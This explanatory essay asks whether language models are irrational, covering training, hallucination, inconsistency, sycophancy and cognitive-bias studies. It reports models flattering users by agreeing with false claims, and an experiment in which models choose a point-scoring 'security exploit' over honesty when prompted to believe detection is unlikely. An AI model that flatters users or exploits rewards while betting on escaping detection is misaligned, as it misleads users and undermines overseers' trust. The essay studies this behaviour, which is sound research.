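# Are language models irrational? Hallucination, inconsistency and sycophancy

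## How language models are trained, and what "rational" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people use them to answer questions, write software and do mathematics. They also fail in ways that would look irrational in a person. A model may invent a birthday for a real man, give a different one when asked again, or drop a correct answer because a user doubted it. Whether these failures make a language model irrational depends on how models come to produce their answers and on what "rational" means.

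### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give a simplified example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The model computes a raw score of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

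The scores depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers inside the network, its weights. Developers first set these by pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. Nobody has to mark the answers, since the text itself supplies the right token. Each prediction incurs a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log (probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

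The loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word was "all", and about 2.53 if it was "that". The training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss.

Models learn many facts this way. A network can predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" more easily if it has somehow stored the fact, and the same is true of a sentence saying who wrote *A Room of One's Own* (both examples are Jurafsky and Martin's). But the formula has no term for truth. Average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text, so where the sources disagree about a fact, the best possible predictor divides its probability among their versions.

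To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. If the program always picks the most probable token, which Jurafsky and Martin call greedy decoding, the same prompt always gives the same answer, but the prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore use sampling, which draws the token at random with the probabilities as weights. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one shrinks them. In the example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10, each of the four words has a chance of roughly one in four.

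Sampling is the simplest reason why one prompt can yield different answers. Each token the program draws becomes part of the input for the next, so an early difference affects the rest of the answer. If an answer about a birthday begins with "March", everything after it continues from March. The same set of probabilities can therefore produce two conflicting answers, and a researcher who wants to know those probabilities has to ask many times or read them directly from the network.

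### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model, continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output starts with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ends up on plant breeders' rights and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, replies to the same prompt in two sentences, giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

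Post-training is the name for this further training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to a curated set of questions and instructions with good responses. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these verdicts to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a single score, r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the verdicts like this:

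P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Under this formula, a response that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of comparisons. In the last step, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Lambert stresses, the reward is at best a proxy for what they want, and a model can keep gaining reward after its answers have stopped improving. The score tracks which response people preferred, which is often the true one, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

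Mathematics and code provide a more direct training signal, because a program can often check whether the final answer is right. Training on such checks (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) has done much to produce reasoning models, which write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that didn't write a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and gave a forced explanation of how each line fit. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose coffee beans. The chain of thought consists of sampled tokens, like everything else the model writes, and it can also go wrong, by straying from the problem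 or repeating itself. But it lets the model compare possible answers before giving one.

### Hallucination, inconsistency and sycophancy

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

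Inconsistency means that answers from one model differ where they should agree, or cannot all be true or all be rational together. The three birthdays are one example. Kalai and colleagues also asked the same model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" on some attempts and "3" on others. The correct answer is 1. Conflicts can also arise between answers to rewordings of a question, or between answers to different questions that bear on each other. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, as this one would have been if it had answered "3" all ten times.

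Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence warrants. For example, a model might correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, then apologise and agree when the user replies that it is surely Sydney. Users often have relevant knowledge, so an objection is some evidence of a mistake, and a model that ignored all objections would also be at fault. Calling a change of answer sycophantic therefore requires some idea of how much weight the objection deserved.

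### Standards of rationality

Rationality has no agreed definition. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the definitions used in computer science, economics, philosophy and psychology. A basic division is between rational reasoning, which concerns how someone reaches conclusions, and rational behaviour, which concerns whether their actions serve their goals.

The traditional standard for reasoning is what the philosopher Edward Stein called the Standard Picture. On this view, to be rational is to reason by principles that come from logic, probability theory and similar fields. Logic rules out believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Probability theory governs credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that represent how strongly someone believes a proposition. Anyone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain should have a credence of 0.3 that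 it won't. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a language model's probabilities concern which token comes next in a text, so treating them as credences requires a further argument.

Probability theory also fixes how credences should change with new evidence. The rule is Bayes' rule, and its handiest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis H is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a piece of evidence E:

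P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the Australia example, with invented numbers, the credence in Canberra starts at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If users object to 20% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is one third, so an objection lowers the odds to 3 to 1 and the credence to 0.75. The objection should therefore lower confidence in the answer without changing it. Switching to Sydney would make sense only if objections were more than nine times as common after wrong answers as after right ones.

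The usual standard for rational behaviour is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. To find an action's expected utility, multiply each possible outcome's probability by its utility and add the results. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1, getting soaked has a utility of −5, and staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 0. At a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −1.5, so it is better to carry it. At a 10% chance, leaving it has an expected utility of −0.5, so it is better to leave it.

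Researchers usually can't measure utilities directly, however. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices. Under this approach, the test of rationality is whether someone's choices are consistent. For example, no fixed set of utilities could lead someone to pick tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea.

These standards ask for more time, memory and computation than any real reasoner has. Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on early AI, argued that people "satisfice": they set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. He called this bounded rationality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later distinguished four goals that a designer of artificial agents might have, and a chess program makes it easy to see how they differ:

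- Perfect rationality: the program maximises expected utility with every move.
- Calculative rationality: it would find the best move eventually, though perhaps after its clock has run out.
- Bounded rationality: it satisfices in Simon's sense, and plays the first move that is good enough.
- Bounded optimality: it does at least as well, in expectation, as any other program could on the same machine.

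Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think that bounded optimality is arguably the best of the four frameworks, though they concede that it is hard to achieve. The choice of framework can determine whether a mistake counts as irrational. Psychologists have argued for decades about people who break the rules of logic and probability in experiments, a dispute some of them call the "rationality wars". One camp sees the errors as signs of irrationality, while the other replies that the same habits of thought are sensible for a mind with limited time and attention. A language model's mistakes can be interpreted in the same two ways.

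### Irrational or arational

Calling something irrational assumes that standards of rationality apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the standards apply to her and she fails to meet them. Hofweber and colleagues use a toaster as an example of something arational. It has no beliefs that could contradict one another, so the standards don't apply to it.

In a loose sense, any machine is rational if it does what its designers built it to do, and this includes a working toaster. Hofweber and colleagues use a more demanding sense. They ask whether a system has internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world and can be assessed as well or badly formed. For a language model, the first question is whether these standards apply to it, and only then whether it meets them. A model's good answers do not settle whether the standards apply, since people can learn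 a great deal from a dictionary without supposing that it knows anything.

Researchers hold three views on whether language models are irrational. The first is that they are, because the rules of logic and probability apply to their answers and the answers break them. The second, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi put forward, is that the models only look irrational, because they are good at predicting the next token (generative rationality) but people judge them on whether their statements fit the evidence and each other (epistemic rationality). The third is that standards of rationality may not apply to some or all language models, because a system can produce fluent statements about the world without having any beliefs.

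## The view that language models are irrational

The most direct way to argue that language models are irrational is to judge them by the same rules as people. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) apply the Standard Picture to both. On this definition, any agent whose reasoning breaks the rules of logic and probability is irrational, whatever it is made of and however it learned to reason. A doctor who gives a patient far too high a probability of disease after a positive test breaks the same rule as a chatbot that gives the same answer.

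Psychologists already had tests for this. Over several decades they had collected puzzles to which most people give the same wrong answer, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote many of them. In the most famous one, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? As Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) recount in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, about 80–90% of the original participants chose the second option. Probability theory rules it out:

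P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist given teller)

The last factor is at most 1, so the product can't exceed P(teller). Suppose 200 women fit Linda's description, 10 of them are bank tellers, and 9 of those 10 are active feminists. Then the chance that Linda is a teller is 5%, and the chance that she is both is 4.5%. The description makes the second option sound more like Linda, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

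### Seven models and twelve puzzles

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave twelve such tasks to seven models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion weights). They gave each model each task ten times, for a total of 120 answers per model. They then checked whether each final answer was correct and whether it was human-like. A correct answer counted as human-like if the reasoning behind it was sound, and a wrong one if it was the mistake people typically make.

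GPT-4 did best, with a correct answer and sound reasoning in 69.2% of runs. Claude 2 did so in 55%. The smallest Llama 2 was wrong in 77.5% of runs and reached a correct answer by sound reasoning in only three of its 120. Assessing the reasoning as well as the answer changed the results considerably. For example, one task was to judge which of two school programmes a class probably belongs to, given its share of boys. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each answered correctly all ten times but never gave a sound argument.

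Most of the models' errors were miscalculations, factual mistakes or arguments that stopped making sense halfway through, rather than the human biases that the tasks were designed to reveal. Those biases appeared in five of GPT-4's 23 wrong answers and 20 of the smallest Llama 2 model's 93.

The Monty Hall problem produced a good example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant should switch, though most people think it makes no difference. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door, so the chance of his opening door 3 was only 50%. The evidence is therefore twice as probable if the car is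 behind door 2, and by Bayes' rule the odds are 2 to 1 that it is there.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi print one answer from Llama 2 7b to the Monty Hall problem, in which the host has opened door 2. The answer begins with the common human view that switching doesn't matter, then continues with the claim that contestants who keep door 1 "will lose the game" and those who switch to door 3 "will win the game". Its next sentence is "In either case, the outcome is the same." The answer contradicts itself within a few lines, whereas a person who gets the problem wrong usually has a consistent, though mistaken, picture of two equally good doors.

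Bard made a similar error on a puzzle about postage. The task was to choose which of four letters to turn over to check the rule that letters to the USA need at least a 90-cent stamp. In its explanation, Bard correctly chose the letter with a 50-cent stamp and the one addressed to the USA, but its final answer included only the one addressed to the USA.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi count variation between runs as another kind of irrationality. GPT-4 ranked the statements about Linda correctly in six runs out of ten, and Claude 2 in two. The researchers could have removed most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, but they kept the default settings because most users do. That is a fair way to test what users receive, but it means they measured the model together with its sampling procedure. A later section considers whether newer models still vary this much.

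### How people do on the same tasks

Bruckmaier and colleagues had given several of these puzzles to 2,643 school students in Luxembourg, aged 16 to 18, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took much of their wording from that study. The table shows how often the final answer was correct, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The figures for models come from ten runs each, so they are rough.

| Task | Students | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 7b |
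|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | 16% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Which cards to turn over (letters and numbers) | 14% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Which letters to turn over (postage) | 29% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Hospital births | 10% | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| HIV test, in percentages | 2% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| HIV test, in numbers of people | 10–11% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Monty Hall, with the three cases listed | 67% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

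The HIV task is the closest to a real decision. One person in 10,000 has the virus. The test detects every infection and gives a false positive for 0.01% of uninfected people. The students had to find the probability that someone who tests positive is infected. The odds of infection start at 1 to 9,999, and a positive result is 10,000 times as probable for an infected person, so the new odds are about 1 to 1. The answer is 50%, which 98% of the students missed.

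GPT-4 and Claude 2 beat the students on every task in the table, so anyone who calls the models irrational on this evidence has to say the same of most teenagers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi would agree, since the puzzles became famous by showing that people often fail to reason rationally. Their stronger argument is that the models make a different kind of error. People may neglect the base rate of a disease, but they rarely work out the right answer and then write down a different one, as the models sometimes do.

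### Famous puzzles and training data

The table also shows that students did twice as well on the postage puzzle as on the logically identical card version, whereas GPT-4 and Claude 2 did worse on the postage puzzle. The familiar setting makes the rule easier for students to follow. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had expected the easier versions to help the models too, but this happened only with the HIV task. They suggest that the classic puzzles were probably in the training data, often with their solutions.

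Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, had found the same problem with an older OpenAI model. They gave GPT-3 twelve classic tasks. It answered six correctly and made the typical human mistake on the other six, including the Linda problem. On these results alone, it looked much like a human participant. Then they made small changes to the tasks. The card puzzle shows A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7, but when the same cards came in the order 4, 7, A, K, it picked A and K. In another puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. People tend to say 10 cents. GPT-3 did too, even when the text was changed to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, which is impossible.

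Binz and Schulz concluded that such puzzles can't show whether a model is reasoning or repeating its training data. They then tested GPT-3 on more than 13,000 choices between gambles, far too many for all of them to be famous examples. The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people. It also showed three of six known human biases, including a preference for certain gains over risky ones with a slightly higher expected value.

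Another remedy is to write new puzzles. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and gave them to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model has to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The smallest models mostly wrote nonsense. Larger ones increasingly gave the tempting answer, and one late version of GPT-3 gave it 80% of the time and the correct answer 5% of the time. Human participants were correct 38% of the time. ChatGPT was correct 59% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 96% with GPT-4, which never gave the tempting answer.

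The human-like errors appeared as models improved and disappeared as they improved further. This fits the nonsense from the smallest Llama 2, and it suggests that a verdict of irrationality applies to particular models, not to language models in general. But new wording doesn't fully resolve the worry about training data, because the 150 puzzles came from three templates, and a model can learn a template. One of the three could be solved by repeating a number from the question. Hagendorff and colleagues raised that late GPT-3's accuracy on it from 2% to 92% by showing the model two solved examples.

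Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi make two points in reply to the objection about training data. First, no model named the puzzle it was solving, apart from Monty Hall and, in Bard's case, Linda. Second, having seen a puzzle evidently didn't guarantee a correct answer, since the same model was right on one run and wrong on the next. The first point is weak, because Claude 2 never named Monty Hall and still got it right every time, but the second is better. If the models had seen the solutions, their scores probably overstated their ability, and their errors are all the more striking.

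### Which errors remain

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, found that the latest models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on classic puzzles. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises in probability and 0.59 on 20 problems with a counterintuitive answer. ChatGPT 5.4 with a chain of thought scored highest on the harder set, at 0.84. The models were nearly perfect on most well-known paradoxes, but performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems in a new story. The drop may understate the effect of familiarity, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise.

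One of the new problems looks like Monty Hall but has the opposite answer. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep because a billionaire will pay a great deal for it. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other two to reveal a sheep, choosing at random if both hide sheep. He reveals the ordinary sheep, so the contestant's door must hide either the valuable sheep or the car. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, there was a 50% chance that he would. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of staying, but several models answered "switch".

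The models more likely made these errors because the wording called up a familiar solution than because they lacked mathematical ability. The arithmetic is trivial and, as Avena and colleagues acknowledge, language models were already contributing to research mathematics. However, the twenty problems were chosen for their difficulty, so they can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, and the researchers didn't report how people do on them.

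Other tests look for the influence of irrelevant details. *The Bias is in the Details*, the largest of them, covers eight biases; *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) draws on more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. According to Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, it found behaviour consistent with a bias in 18–57% of cases. Kraishan's own experiment used seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 30 business scenarios in two versions each. The versions differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision, such as an arbitrary number placed before an estimate. The models answered on a numbered scale, and the bias score was

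s = k × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. A model that ignored the detail would score 0.

All seven models showed anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The average score was 0.163, a shift of about 1.6 points on an eleven-point scale. Framing also had an effect, but in the opposite direction to the human one (−0.336). A model with this reversed effect doesn't share the human bias, but its answer still depends on whether the text describes the same outcomes as gains or losses. The largest average reversal was on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Kraishan points out that an agent that maximised expected value would also answer that way, so this score is misleading as a measure of irrationality.

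Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the biases, but in Avena and colleagues' experiment, models with a chain of thought generally did better on the counterintuitive problems. These results are compatible because a model can work out the answer to a probability puzzle step by step, but often has nothing to check the anchor against when it makes an estimate in a business scenario. Kraishan used only five scenarios per bias, which is enough to establish anchoring and the framing reversal but too few for firm conclusions about the other four biases.

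### Performance and competence

Another objection is that a wrong answer may not show a lack of ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is what they are able to do. A child who can add may still fail an addition test in a language she doesn't read. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who applied this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines in 2020. On this argument, such comparisons should be "species-fair", because a machine may fail for superficial reasons when a test was designed for people.

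In their own study, the largest Llama 2 gave no answer in 41.7% of runs. It refused to rank the statements about Linda on the grounds that the question contained harmful gender stereotypes. That refusal is evidence of how Meta trained the model to avoid offence, not of whether it could compare two probabilities. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to their puzzles, the late version of GPT-3 went from 5% correct to 28%. Some of its earlier failures had evidently come from answering immediately without any working.

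Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reply that if language models are meant to produce human-like language, tasks designed for humans are the right way to evaluate them. This is a good reason to grade the answers by human standards, and the answers are what matter to someone who relies on a chatbot's advice. It is a less convincing defence of the claim that the models *reason* irrationally, which needs evidence about how they produced their answers. The researchers judged the reasoning by the models' written explanations, but Kraishan cites earlier experiments in which a model's written reasoning justified an answer that depended on a cue the reasoning never mentioned.

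Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether every bias is an error. People prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are mathematically identical. But a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because it compares well with the alternatives, in which case a patient who responds to the wording is using real information. This argument has some force against tests of framing, but much less against the HIV task, where no context makes a wrong probability useful.

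### A broader definition

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, offer a definition that covers more than logic and probability. They propose four axioms for a rational agent:

- Information grounding: its decisions rest on facts and on the information it receives.
- Logical consistency: it doesn't contradict itself, its conclusions follow from its premises, and it reaches the same decision on equivalent versions of a problem.
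- Invariance from irrelevant context: details that have no bearing on the problem don't sway it.
- Orderability of preference: it can rank its options and choose the best by expected outcome.

The changed order of the cards and the effect of anchors are failures of the second and third axioms. Tests of the fourth, covered in their own section below, check whether a model's choices fit any set of utilities. The first axiom makes the biggest difference, because Jiang and colleagues count hallucination as irrational in itself. Under the 2024 definition, invented birthdays break a rule of logic only when they conflict with each other. The broader definition blurs the line between irrationality and error. Someone who reasons carefully from an incorrect textbook will say false things, but few people would call her irrational.

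Jiang and colleagues describe the axioms as "necessary, though not sufficient". Failing one of them is therefore enough to show that an agent is not rational, but satisfying all four doesn't show that it is. They apply the axioms to whole systems, however, so a model that fails them on its own could be part of a system that satisfies them. Their survey is mainly about ways to repair the failures, such as letting a model look up documents, pass calculations to a program or debate its answer with other models.

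Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi called a set of benchmarks for rationality the "holy grail" of this research. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) is one attempt, which converts the results of psychological tests into scores from 0 (least rational) to 1. Some of these tests rely on self-assessment, which raises the problem of species-fairness again. One measures the "bias blind spot", the tendency to consider oneself less biased than others, but a model that rates itself less biased than most people may be right.

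### What would count against the view

Good evidence against this view would be a model that did as well on disguised problems as on the originals, gave the same answer when a researcher reordered the options or asked again, and scored near zero on tests like Kraishan's. High scores on the famous puzzles would not be enough, since memory could explain them. The errors that Binz and Schulz found on those puzzles have largely disappeared, so there is no obvious reason why the remaining ones should be permanent. The view would also be weaker if the errors depended on how researchers asked the question, because they would then be failures of performance.

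Test scores can't settle whether the rules apply to language models, and they don't explain why a model breaks them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi are themselves cautious on the second point. Their survey lists the 2024 study among those in which language models "appear irrational".

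## The view that language models only look irrational

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, who ran the tests on Linda and Monty Hall, have also argued that language models only appear irrational. In a 2025 revision of their survey, they argue that models appear this way because people judge them by a goal other than the one developers trained them for. The models still gave wrong answers on the tests, but those answers may not be failures of reasoning.

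The argument depends on a narrow use of the word "irrational". Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reserve it for behaviour that is suboptimal whatever the goal. They call irrationality merely perceived when the behaviour serves a goal the observer doesn't know about or has misunderstood. For example, a robot that learns its way through a maze by trial and error will sometimes turn at random. A single turn looks senseless to a passer-by, but random exploration helps many learning systems find better routes.

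### Two goals and two standards

Pretraining rewards only generative rationality, but people read the output as statements and judge it by epistemic rationality. A model can do well by the first standard and still do badly on a psychologist's puzzle, which measures only the second. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that people would probably consider models boundedly rational if the models produced embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent text inside a network) instead of words.

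The two standards can conflict even in a very simple case. Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon repeat the myth that it is, and 30% deny it. If a model gives the myth a probability of q, then

average loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln (1 − q)

At q = 0.7 the loss is 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the lowest possible. If a model gave the myth a probability of only 0.1 because it is false, its loss would be 1.64 nats. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards 0.7. If a user samples ten answers from the best possible predictor at temperature 1, about seven will state the myth as fact and about three will contradict them by denying it.

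Real text contains more clues than this. A good predictor would give the myth a lower probability in an astronomy textbook than in a list of fun facts, so a low loss requires some knowledge of who tends to write what. But a model can achieve a low loss without giving the textbook's answer when a user asks.

Post-training adds more goals, such as giving answers that people like and that do no harm. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call the result "rationality entanglement", in which several kinds of rationality overlap in one system and sometimes conflict. For example, an assistant that has learned to reject the Great Wall myth is epistemically better than its base model but generatively worse, since its loss on the original texts is higher. They use the term "GenAI Evaluation Paradox" for the wider mismatch between what developers train generative systems to maximise and what people evaluate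 them on. They suggest bringing the training goals closer to the evaluations, perhaps with specialised systems that maximise accuracy for critical decisions and originality for creative work.

They also acknowledge that almost nobody uses a language model just to predict the next token, which makes it hard to accept their claim that people are "in a sense evaluating these models incorrectly". If a company sells a model as a source of answers, it is fair to test the answers. Their argument works better as an explanation of false answers, which may show that training succeeded at the wrong task.

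### Copied errors and new ones

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi divide language models' apparent irrationality into two kinds. Mimetic irrationality comes from the training data. Many people have written that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem, so a model that predicts their writing well will sometimes make the same mistake. Emergent irrationality, which is not in the data, includes invented facts, contradictions and incorrect explanations. Some of it comes from later training such as RLHF, which can teach a model to flatter.

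The argument from prediction explains mimetic errors well, but it explains many emergent errors poorly. For example, Llama 2 7b gave a self-contradictory answer to the Monty Hall problem. Human authors rarely write anything like that, so a good predictor would have given it a very low probability. The answer therefore fails as prediction as well as reasoning. The same is probably true of many of the miscalculations and broken arguments that made up most of the errors in the 2024 tests.

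Invented birthdays are easier to defend. If nothing in the data reveals a man's birthday, even an ideal predictor has to spread its probability across the possible dates, and sampling then picks one (a later section covers this argument). Only some emergent errors are therefore successes at another goal, and each case has to be judged separately.

### Rational pursuit of a proxy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical version of this view for learning from feedback. It uses a framework from economics in which an agent always takes the best action according to its beliefs, but those beliefs are "misspecified", meaning that none of the possibilities the agent can represent is the true one.

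In their model of sycophancy, the agent either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects the mistake. Raters approve of agreement with probability p(S) and of honesty with probability p(H). The agent doesn't know these rates and can't represent them separately. It has a single number, θ:

P(approval if it agrees) = θ

P(approval if it is honest) = 1 − θ

These beliefs leave no room for raters who usually approve of both. If the agent agrees in a share π of its answers, the θ that best fits the feedback is

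θ = π × p(S) + (1 − π) × (1 − p(H))

The agent's best choice is to agree if θ is above 0.5 and to be honest if it is below.

Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 80% of honest ones, so honesty is the better policy. An agent that always agrees gets 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6 and infers that honesty would get only 40%. It keeps agreeing and never collects the evidence that would correct it. An agent that is always honest sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest. The tipping point is π = 0.75, so an agent that starts out agreeing in more than three quarters of its answers ends up always agreeing.

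The table shows how this agent compares with one that can learn both rates. The percentages are illustrative.

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent that can learn both rates | Agent with the single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Honest | Either habit can last |
| 80% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 30% | 40% | Honest | Alternates |
| 30% | 80% | Honest | Honest |

In the second row, the agent's limited beliefs make no difference because raters prefer agreement, so even a perfectly informed agent would agree. The problem there is the reward. The beliefs matter in the first and third rows, where honesty earns more approval but the agent may not settle on it. Xu and colleagues call an action "Berk-Nash rationalizable" if it belongs to a set in which each action is the best choice under some belief that best fits the feedback from actions in the set. Sycophancy is rationalizable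 in every row but the last.

The same equations describe hallucination if the choice is between a fluent falsehood and a less polished truth. The trap then arises only if raters often approve of fluent falsehoods. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Plausibility as Failure*. Over three rounds of evaluation, as the tasks became denser, their human evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written errors as credible.

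To test the theory, Xu and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, queries that contained factual errors. After each answer, they added simulated approval or disapproval to the prompt. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see the last ten. The models were nearly always honest when honesty usually won approval and agreement usually didn't. Their behaviour varied widely when both usually won approval, and they switched between honesty and agreement most often when neither did.

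This fits the theory, but it would also fit a much simpler habit of repeating an answer after approval and changing it after disapproval. That habit produces the most switching when both answers usually fail. The results therefore don't show that the models hold the limited beliefs in the equations. The results also apply only to learning within a prompt, since the researchers didn't retrain any model.

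A second experiment shows a deeper problem with calling such behaviour rational. The models chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a security exploit that gained 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. The exploit has the higher expected value only if the risk of detection is below 45%. With a system prompt designed to keep their estimate of the risk at around 10% or less, the models chose the exploit almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Xu and colleagues' framework can justify this choice because it was rational given that estimate. But the estimate was absurd given the failures recorded in the prompt, and an agent that cannot learn from its losses lacks epistemic rationality.

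### Predicting errors from the training task

If training goals explain the models' errors, they should also help researchers predict new ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They borrowed an approach from cognitive science, which is to study a system through the problem it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, has a better spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on stored seeds. The researchers expected training on next-word prediction (autoregression) to affect the models' answers even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

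Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't matter. But a language model looks for a probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output)

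With a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the correct message and 0 for all others, which makes the second irrelevant. But a network's estimates are rarely that exact. Several candidate messages keep some probability, so the network tends to favour those that are more common as text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network should behave as if it performed this calculation, not that it actually performs it.

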